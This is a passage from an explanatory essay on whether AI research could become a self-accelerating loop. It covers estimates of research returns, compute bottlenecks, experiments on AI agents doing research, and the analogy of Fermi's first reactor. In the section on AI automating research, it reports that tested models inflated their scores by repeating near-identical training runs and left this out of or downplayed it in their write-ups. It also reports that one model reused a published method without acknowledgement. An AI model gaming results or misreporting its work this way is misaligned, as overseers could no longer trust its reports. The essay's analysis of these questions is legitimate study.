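Nobody has yet observed a loop in which AI does all the research, so the estimates come from research done by people. Suppose that efficiency and the number of researchers have both been growing at steady percentage rates. The extra researchers must then be exactly offsetting the extra difficulty of finding improvements. In Jones's equation, β times the growth rate of efficiency then equals λ times the growth rate of research input, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles three times while the workforce doubles twice, r is 1.5.

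For image recognition, Forethought relied on an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as the input and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software included 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson compared a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

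They then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high if they counted improvements made after a model's main training run, and perhaps twice as high again because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. This raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. Finally, they cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for testing their ideas, and researchers with a fixed amount might find fewer improvements.

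These adjustments are judgements, and they can be large enough to change the conclusion about whether the loop accelerates. Doubling an estimate of 0.8 gives 1.6, and halving an estimate of 1.4 gives 0.7. Either change crosses the threshold of 1, above which the loop accelerates.

An older survey of methods, *Estimating Idea Production* by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), put r at 0.83 for computer chess. Chess programs are very different from language models, and the figure is now mostly of historical interest, but it does show that careful people can measure a field of AI software and get an answer below one. Ho returned to the subject with Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They found suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration. They also thought the data were weak and the models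 misspecified, and wanted targeted experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a further estimate in 2025, again from image recognition. Tadepalli sets these results side by side:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
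| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above one. That is the most relevant field, so the result deserves some weight, but its authors also say that the data cannot settle the matter.

### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

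Tadepalli's model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but it has to spread the same computers over all of them, and the automated workforce never grows. Both kinds of progress need returns above one for the loop to keep accelerating, and in the long run the kind with the lower returns determines the pace.

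Ord calls the model with L = C × A something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, not just more efficient. This is reasonable if AI can already do all of the research, as the model assumes. As long as some tasks still need people, a rise in efficiency alone could stall.

To estimate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli combines four measures of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models that anyone can download. Excluding gains from cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three measures of training. On the weighted average of all four, efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, while the staff of leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year.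 Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then uses 96 tasks that METR timed people doing to estimate how much of researchers' time goes on tasks of each length. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

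The final input is how far plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others. Nobody has measured this for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value from an economic model of automation. The resulting estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The return of 3.45 depends heavily on the longest tasks in METR's collection, and only 15 of the timed tasks took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs picked at random from their plausible ranges. The median return for capability was only 2.01, because several inputs could easily be far below their central values but not far above them.

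Both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the return on capability was above one. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

### Why the sign remains open

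An interval for r that contains 1 leaves open whether the loop speeds up or slows down. This is worse than not knowing whether a growth rate is 2% or 4%, which is often tolerable because the two are similar in kind. Suppose again that the first doubling takes a year and λ is 0.6. Ten doublings then take about four years at the top of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency, where r is 2.52, and about 240 years at the bottom, where r is 0.45.

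Some of this is noise, which more data would reduce, but much of it comes from disagreement about what to count. If Tadepalli had used only the cost of running models, the returns for efficiency would be about 1.36. They would be about 0.1 if he had used only the one of the three training measures that counts improvements that help models of every size and leaves out those that help mainly large ones. If the compute used for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff, research input has grown faster than headcount, and the returns fall to 0.8. All of these choices are defensible, and some of them put the loop on opposite sides of the threshold.

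According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could presumably measure this rate much better than outsiders can, though they may not be willing to publish it.

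If r is close to one, whether it is above or below one matters less than it seems to, at least at first, and Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 given the data. An r of 2 or 0.5 would have much more dramatic consequences, and the evidence does not rule out either.

### While people still do part of the work

The condition that r is above one applies to a loop in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that also applies when people still do some of the research. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This occurs when a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. In the equation with p, this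 again means that p is above one.

They split the condition into three factors, whose product has to be above one:

- the returns to research, which is r again;
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort;
- how much better software adds to the AI's capability.

For the first factor, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly one. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at one, the loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

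There is very little evidence on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that AI was making them four times as productive. Even that estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, works out to about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

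On this evidence, the loop was not self-amplifying over that period. But the authors don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over a year and a half could also hide a higher figure for the most recent models.

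Even a loop that starts to accelerate may not keep accelerating, because these factors can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one a million times more efficient but leaves the other unchanged, total efficiency still doesn't quite double. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

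The returns to research must eventually fall, reaching zero at the physical limit of what a fixed set of computers can do. Forethought sees little reason to think this limit lies just above the first AI that can do all the research. It infers that the sooner such AI arrives, the more likely it is that r will still be above one when it does.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

People argued about this question long before they had figures for it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky called it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. The problem is to work out how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

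Much of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so natural selection would probably not have kept enlarging it if each addition had been much less useful than the one before. He inferred that the returns to better minds had not fallen steeply between apes and humans. He also thought that records of past technology understate what AI could do. The engineers who kept Moore's law going had the same kind of brain throughout, whereas an AI that designed better chips could think faster by running on them.

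The second point is sound but limited, and it is the reason for putting L = C × A into Jones's equation. The argument from evolution is harder to use. It suggests that greater intelligence stayed useful, but r also depends on how much work it takes to design a more intelligent mind, and the fossil record provides little evidence of how hard that would be for engineers.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI should either level off or take off abruptly, because gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. The two worked cases suggest that gradual improvement is possible over a wider range of returns than he thought. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take between 7.5 and 16.7 years across the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and several published estimates are in or near that range. All of these times would be shorter if the first doubling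 took less than a year.

His main opponent in 2008 was the economist Robin Hanson, in a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson held that most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread between organisations through trade and copying. A single project that improved itself would therefore struggle to get far ahead of everyone else. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, as one example. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were years ahead of their time, but the team did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak, because the tools did nothing to improve the brains of the people using them. In Jones's terms, people still supplied nearly all of L.

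In an article published the same year, Hanson suggested that once machines could replace most human workers, the world economy might double in a week to a month. But he doubted that one project could achieve anything like this growth by itself.

His point about small innovations is compatible with any value of r. A doubling of efficiency might come from one big idea or a thousand small ones, and r depends only on how much work it takes to find them. But if the ideas are mostly small, a single discovery is unlikely to cause a sudden jump.

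Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff at the leading companies, which assumes that these companies produced the improvements themselves. If they instead draw on ideas shared across the field, he should divide by the growth of the whole field's workforce, which he gives as only about 23% a year. That would raise the returns for efficiency from 1.07 to more than 4. The loop would then be far more likely to accelerate, but a company that automated only its own research would add to only part of the labour behind its progress.

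## What could hold the loop back: compute, experiments and tasks AI cannot do

In Jones's equation, research labour is the only input. Real laboratories also need computers for their experiments and, for now, people to do the tasks AI can't. Even if r is well above one, the loop will stop accelerating if either input limits progress and better AI doesn't supply more of it.

### Tasks left to people

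Suppose that AI does half the work of a research project instantly, and people do the other half at their usual pace. The project then takes half as long, however clever the AI is. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the project takes a tenth as long. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much faster a program will run on several processors at once. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, the whole project goes

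1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up on half the work makes the project 1.98 times as fast, and the same speed-up on 90% of the work makes it 9.2 times as fast.

The effect is small at first and then grows very quickly. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it too, from ten times to twenty, and at 99% it reaches a hundred. If the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, the company's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. (In reality AI also helps people with most of the rest.)

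So much depends on which tasks people are still doing at the end. Epoch AI has drawn up a first list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, rating each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Such a list can show where the gaps are, but one task that is hard to automate could matter more than fifty easy ones.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the work left to people stays the same, but a laboratory can sometimes change that work. If only a senior researcher can tell which of a hundred ideas is worth testing, AI agents might test all hundred. This would remove the need for the researcher's judgement but take a hundred times as much compute.

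### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research output at the lowest cost will now use more compute per researcher. If it uses 2% more, the elasticity is 2, and if it uses 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5. At an elasticity of zero, the company needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame.

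The usual formula for research output F, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

F = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). Let both inputs start at 1, so that output is 1 as well, and keep compute fixed. Ten times the labour then raises output to 1.82, and even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output and there is no upper limit.

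| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Labour could increase far more than a hundredfold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computers to do the work of about twenty million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If a company went from 5,000 researchers to the equivalent of twenty million, with the same compute for experiments, its research output would double at an elasticity of 0.5, rise about 63-fold at an elasticity of 1 and about a thousandfold at an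 elasticity of 2.

The elasticity also changes the condition for a loop in which AI does all the research to accelerate. If the elasticity is above one, labour can replace compute well enough that the loop accelerates whenever r is above one, as in the previous section. If it is exactly one, and labour and compute have equal weights, r has to be above 2, because a given percentage increase in labour raises research output by only half that percentage. If it is below one, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless improvements get easier to find as research goes on. But if they did get easier, human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI labour, which is hard to believe.

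An elasticity below one can still allow a high ceiling. At 0.9 the loop must eventually run short of compute, but by then research output could have risen several hundredfold. People who argue about whether compute and labour are substitutes (above one) or complements (below one) can easily miss this. The difference between 0.5 and 0.9 may well matter more for the danger over a few years than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1.

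### Two estimates with opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they needed the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

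Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. In the first version of the model, this means compute can replace labour quite easily. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee, so the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that compute is useful only for running them. The largest models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if their researchers could not do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable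 from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The first version favours an explosion driven by software alone if r is high enough, while the second practically rules one out, even with more efficient training methods. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. Small experiments then need less compute, but the company also uses the method to improve its largest model, so an experiment near the new frontier needs as much compute as before.

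Neither estimate is solid. The first elasticity stayed above one in most of the variations Whitfill and Wu tried, including 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one puts a ceiling on the gain from unlimited labour. At 0.89, with equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300-fold.

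The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking only about 10% of its research and development compute and experiments taking most of the rest. The two estimates may count different things. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

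The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute is a particular problem for the second version. It forces the number of near-frontier experiments to stay constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. It also undermines their main argument for taking the second version seriously. They point out that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the elasticity a lot, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. But because they set research compute as a fixed share of training compute, the added variable already contains most of what the calculation is meant to explain, so the elasticity would probably have changed even if the first version were correct.

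The companies could help settle this by finding out whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More years of the same data won't settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose two cheaper versions. One varies AI labour instead of human labour, and the other asks research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but they would at least address how much progress depends on labour and compute.

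### Getting more research out of the same computers

A laboratory with enough research compute for one leading training run can do one full-scale experiment, or a thousand experiments if it can learn the same thing from models a thousandth of the size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this multiplier makes no difference as long as it stays constant. But AI might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller models, which would increase the number of useful experiments without any new chips.

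Researchers can already often predict a large model's performance from a series of very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such predictions. They also describe a case where small experiments are misleading. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low, so a laboratory that tested only very small models might have overlooked it.

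AI could also run fewer unproductive experiments. Some evidence suggests that, in some situations, models are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But the benefit is limited. If one experiment in ten now leads to something useful, always picking the right one would produce ten times as many useful results from the same compute, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas.

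Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That is a small reduction, and larger ones would relieve the bottleneck only if experiments didn't grow along with the largest models. Improvements that need little or no compute to test would help more. For example, someone can prove that an algorithm takes fewer steps without training a model.

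AI systems doing research need chips to run, as experiments do, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not say how large the share was, and Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for it at any company. If the share is still small, AI labour can grow a good deal before it takes many chips away from experiments. After that, a larger AI workforce will have less compute for testing its ideas.

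How far these replies go depends on how much compute current research wastes, and nobody has measured that.

### Loops that could supply more compute

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed. But AI can also help increase the supply of compute by designing chips, making them or earning money to buy them.

| Loop | What it could relieve | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Software | shortages of research labour; the cost of experiments | seconds to months |
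| Chip design | shortages of compute | years, because factories have to make the new chips |
| Chip manufacture | shortages of compute | years, or decades for a new kind of chip-making machine |
| Revenue | shortages of compute, data and staff | short if the chips already exist, years if someone has to build more factories |

The software loop is fast because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. The same model can also speed up the slower loops, since chip designers and factory engineers can use it too. But a better model cannot cut the time it takes to build a factory to a few weeks, at least not until robots can do much more of the work.

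AI already helps with chip design. Better designs increase the compute per chip, and better factories produce more chips, so either could relieve a shortage that would otherwise stop the software loop. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. The result is theoretical, and there are no data on which tasks would resist.

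The revenue loop does not depend on scientific discovery. A more capable model earns more money, the company buys more compute, and it trains a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, with some exceptions, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Most of the funding, however, comes from investors who expect future profits. Companies can therefore buy much more compute than their sales would fund, but the loop could slow abruptly if investors stopped expecting those profits.

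In their model the strengths of these loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 dies out on its own, but if the loops through revenue add another 0.4, the total is 1.1 and AI progress accelerates. These numbers are only illustrative, because several of the quantities needed to calculate the real ones have never been measured. An estimate that covers software alone could therefore miss a loop that amplifies itself. The combined loop might still be slow, because part of each improvement has to pass through budgets, factories and power stations before it contributes to further research.

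A shortage of compute also need not stop research. If research output could grow only as fast as the stock of chips, it would still more than triple each year at the recent rate. That rate may not last, since electricity, capital and the size of the economy could all limit it.

### Whether AI can do the hard part of research

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of them, in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

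On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone would therefore have to check everything such an agent reports. If the checking took a tenth as long as the original project, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold, even if the AI did everything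 else instantly.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, probably because they had seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing the published method, which it did not acknowledge, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and neither did a model that was given the text of the paper. These models had trouble making a known idea work, so a lack of ideas was evidently not the only difficulty.

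The test compared the models with only one successful human discovery. People who tried to improve post-training and failed did not publish a method for Epoch AI to use. An average researcher with the same budget might also have achieved little. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably match a successful human project, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical researcher.

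The other experiment is the one Salvaggio described. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did the engineering well, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, using a different set of tools, failed in much the same way.

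*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes the failures its team found after spending more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. Their automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs stopped with more than half the budget for using the AI models unspent.

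This counts against the hope that AI will save compute by choosing better experiments. A model may predict well which of two described ideas will work but still judge poorly, on the first day of its own project, whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong. More chips would not have helped these agents, because they did not use the chips they had.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers acknowledge that they are known for one side of the debate about self-improvement, and they recruited some colleagues who disagree with them. Those colleagues differ on whether the agents lacked creativity or merely got stuck on an early conclusion. If the agents just got stuck, better tools or training might fix the problem fairly soon.

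The latest models have not been tested in either way, but they have been given ordinary office work at Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that neither these two models nor four others met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is stronger evidence about reliability than about scientific invention.

### Progress without open-ended research

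Neither experiment measured how much AI speeds up routine engineering when people choose the direction. An agent that fails to invent a training method may still save researchers weeks of work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model by itself from a fairly vague instruction. But AI can't do every engineering task either. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

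If most progress comes from many small improvements that a program can check, the loop might accelerate without AI becoming good at open-ended research. The team behind the two-paper experiment expects rapid gains of this kind, especially in efficiency, but doubts they would add up to explosive progress. It also leaves open whether the loop needs open-ended research.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skills that improve AI software, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while its broader usefulness rises much more slowly. The software loop would amplify itself but have little effect on the rest of the economy. This is plausible because a program can score a faster algorithm in seconds, while a new drug needs slow and costly trials. Training data may widen the gap. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of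 text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and models can most easily make up the shortfall where a program can check their attempts.

Even when work can be checked, the test can limit improvement. Some agents improve themselves by editing their own code, testing the variants and keeping those that score higher. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that these agents slow down or stall once a fixed test can no longer distinguish better variants from worse ones, and it presents a method for avoiding this. A better test would allow further improvement, but people or AI would have to keep producing better tests.

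Other bottlenecks may go unrecognised because they are not yet slowing anything down. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of electricity for data centres, whose importance few people saw until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against a limit at the current pace, but a shortage that begins only when research goes ten times as fast would not have shown up yet.

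## How the loop differs from a nuclear chain reaction and from building nuclear weapons

People who worry about recursive self-improvement often compare it to either a nuclear chain reaction or the building of nuclear weapons. The chain reaction in a pile of uranium is a feedback loop with a threshold, and this comparison helps with the question of whether AI research could start to amplify itself. Building nuclear weapons took a huge government project, and the weapons do not help build later ones. That comparison is more useful for thinking about whether people could still stop the process.

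### Fission and the multiplication factor

In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which are uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. This was baffling because a barium atom is only a little over half as heavy as a uranium atom. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two and that some of its mass had turned into energy. Within months, physicists at Columbia University showed that a nucleus also releases neutrons when it splits (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). Those neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on.

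Whether this chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. According to Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in reactors and some bombs, releases 2.4 neutrons per fission on average, so k can't be higher than that. In practice k is usually much lower, because many neutrons escape or hit something that absorbs them without splitting.

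In other words, k is the feedback gain of a chain reaction. When k reaches one, physicists call the material critical.

### How Fermi's team approached the threshold

The physicist Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. It was a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, wrote that the greatest single difficulty was probably getting enough graphite and uranium of very high purity, because impurities absorb neutrons and so lower k.

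The team had already built thirty smaller piles, none large enough to go critical, and used measurements from them to design the full one. They also tracked how close the full pile was to the threshold as they built it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and when k is below one, each of these starts a chain that dies out. As in any loop with a gain below one, the total rises steeply near the threshold, from an average of 10 neutrons per chain when k is 0.9 to 100 when k is 0.99. As the pile grew, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped, so k rose and the neutron count rose much faster.

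Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading. The result would fall to zero at the critical size.

| Layers in the pile | Reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
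| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the results for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53. A line through the last two results reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi placed the threshold. The early estimate therefore erred on the safe side by placing the threshold about three layers too early.

Well before the pile could go critical, the builders put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in it. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to going critical. Any one strip could keep k below one. On the afternoon of 1 December 1942 they finished layer 57. Two of the physicists, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, took more measurements and were certain that the pile would go critical if they removed the control rods. They locked the rods in place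 and waited for Fermi and the others.

The next morning George Weil pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each move the counters sped up, and Fermi correctly predicted where the line on the graph would level off. At 11:35 a safety rod slammed into the pile automatically because somebody had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi told Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, that this time the line would keep climbing. For several minutes Fermi calculated the growth rate on a slide rule. It stayed constant, so he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

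With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. (Many later accounts say every two minutes, perhaps confusing the doubling time with what he called the relaxation time, the roughly two minutes the intensity took to grow 2.7-fold.) The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts and went no higher, to keep the radiation outside the building at a safe level.

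The reaction's half a watt would barely light a torch. Fermi later recalled that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed". As the scientists left, a guard asked Zinn whether something had happened. Fermi's wife Laura gave a party for the team that month and heard every man congratulate her husband, but she did not find out why until after the war. The crossing left no mark that an outsider would have recognised, as premise 3 of the argument requires, but the people with the counters knew within minutes.

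### How late neutrons make a reactor controllable

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. In a reactor, each generation of them may last a thousandth of a second or much less. For uranium-235, the remaining 0.65%, called delayed neutrons, come out later, as fragments of the split nucleus decay. Some appear within a fraction of a second and others take more than a minute.

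Nave works out what they do to the speed of a reaction with k at 1.001. At this value it takes 693 generations to double. If every neutron were prompt and a generation took a thousandth of a second, 693 generations would last 0.693 seconds. But if 0.65% of the neutrons are late by an average of 14 seconds, the average generation time is

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 14 = 0.092 seconds

and the same 693 generations last about 64 seconds.

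| | Average generation time | Doubling time | Growth in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt neutrons only | 0.001 seconds | 0.69 seconds | about 10^26 times |
| With delayed neutrons | 0.092 seconds | 64 seconds | 1.9 times |

The value of k is the same in both rows. About one neutron in 150 is delayed, which gives people and machines enough time to react. The effect is larger in reactors with faster prompt neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* gives an example in which delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation from 0.00005 to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600-fold.

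At the Chicago pile's k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If all its neutrons had been prompt and each generation had lasted a thousandth of a second, its power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. It could have gone from half a watt to half a megawatt in less than half a minute. As it was, Fermi found the pile rather easy to run. When the last rod was one centimetre from the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to grow 2.7-fold. To keep the pile steady, an operator only had to move the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

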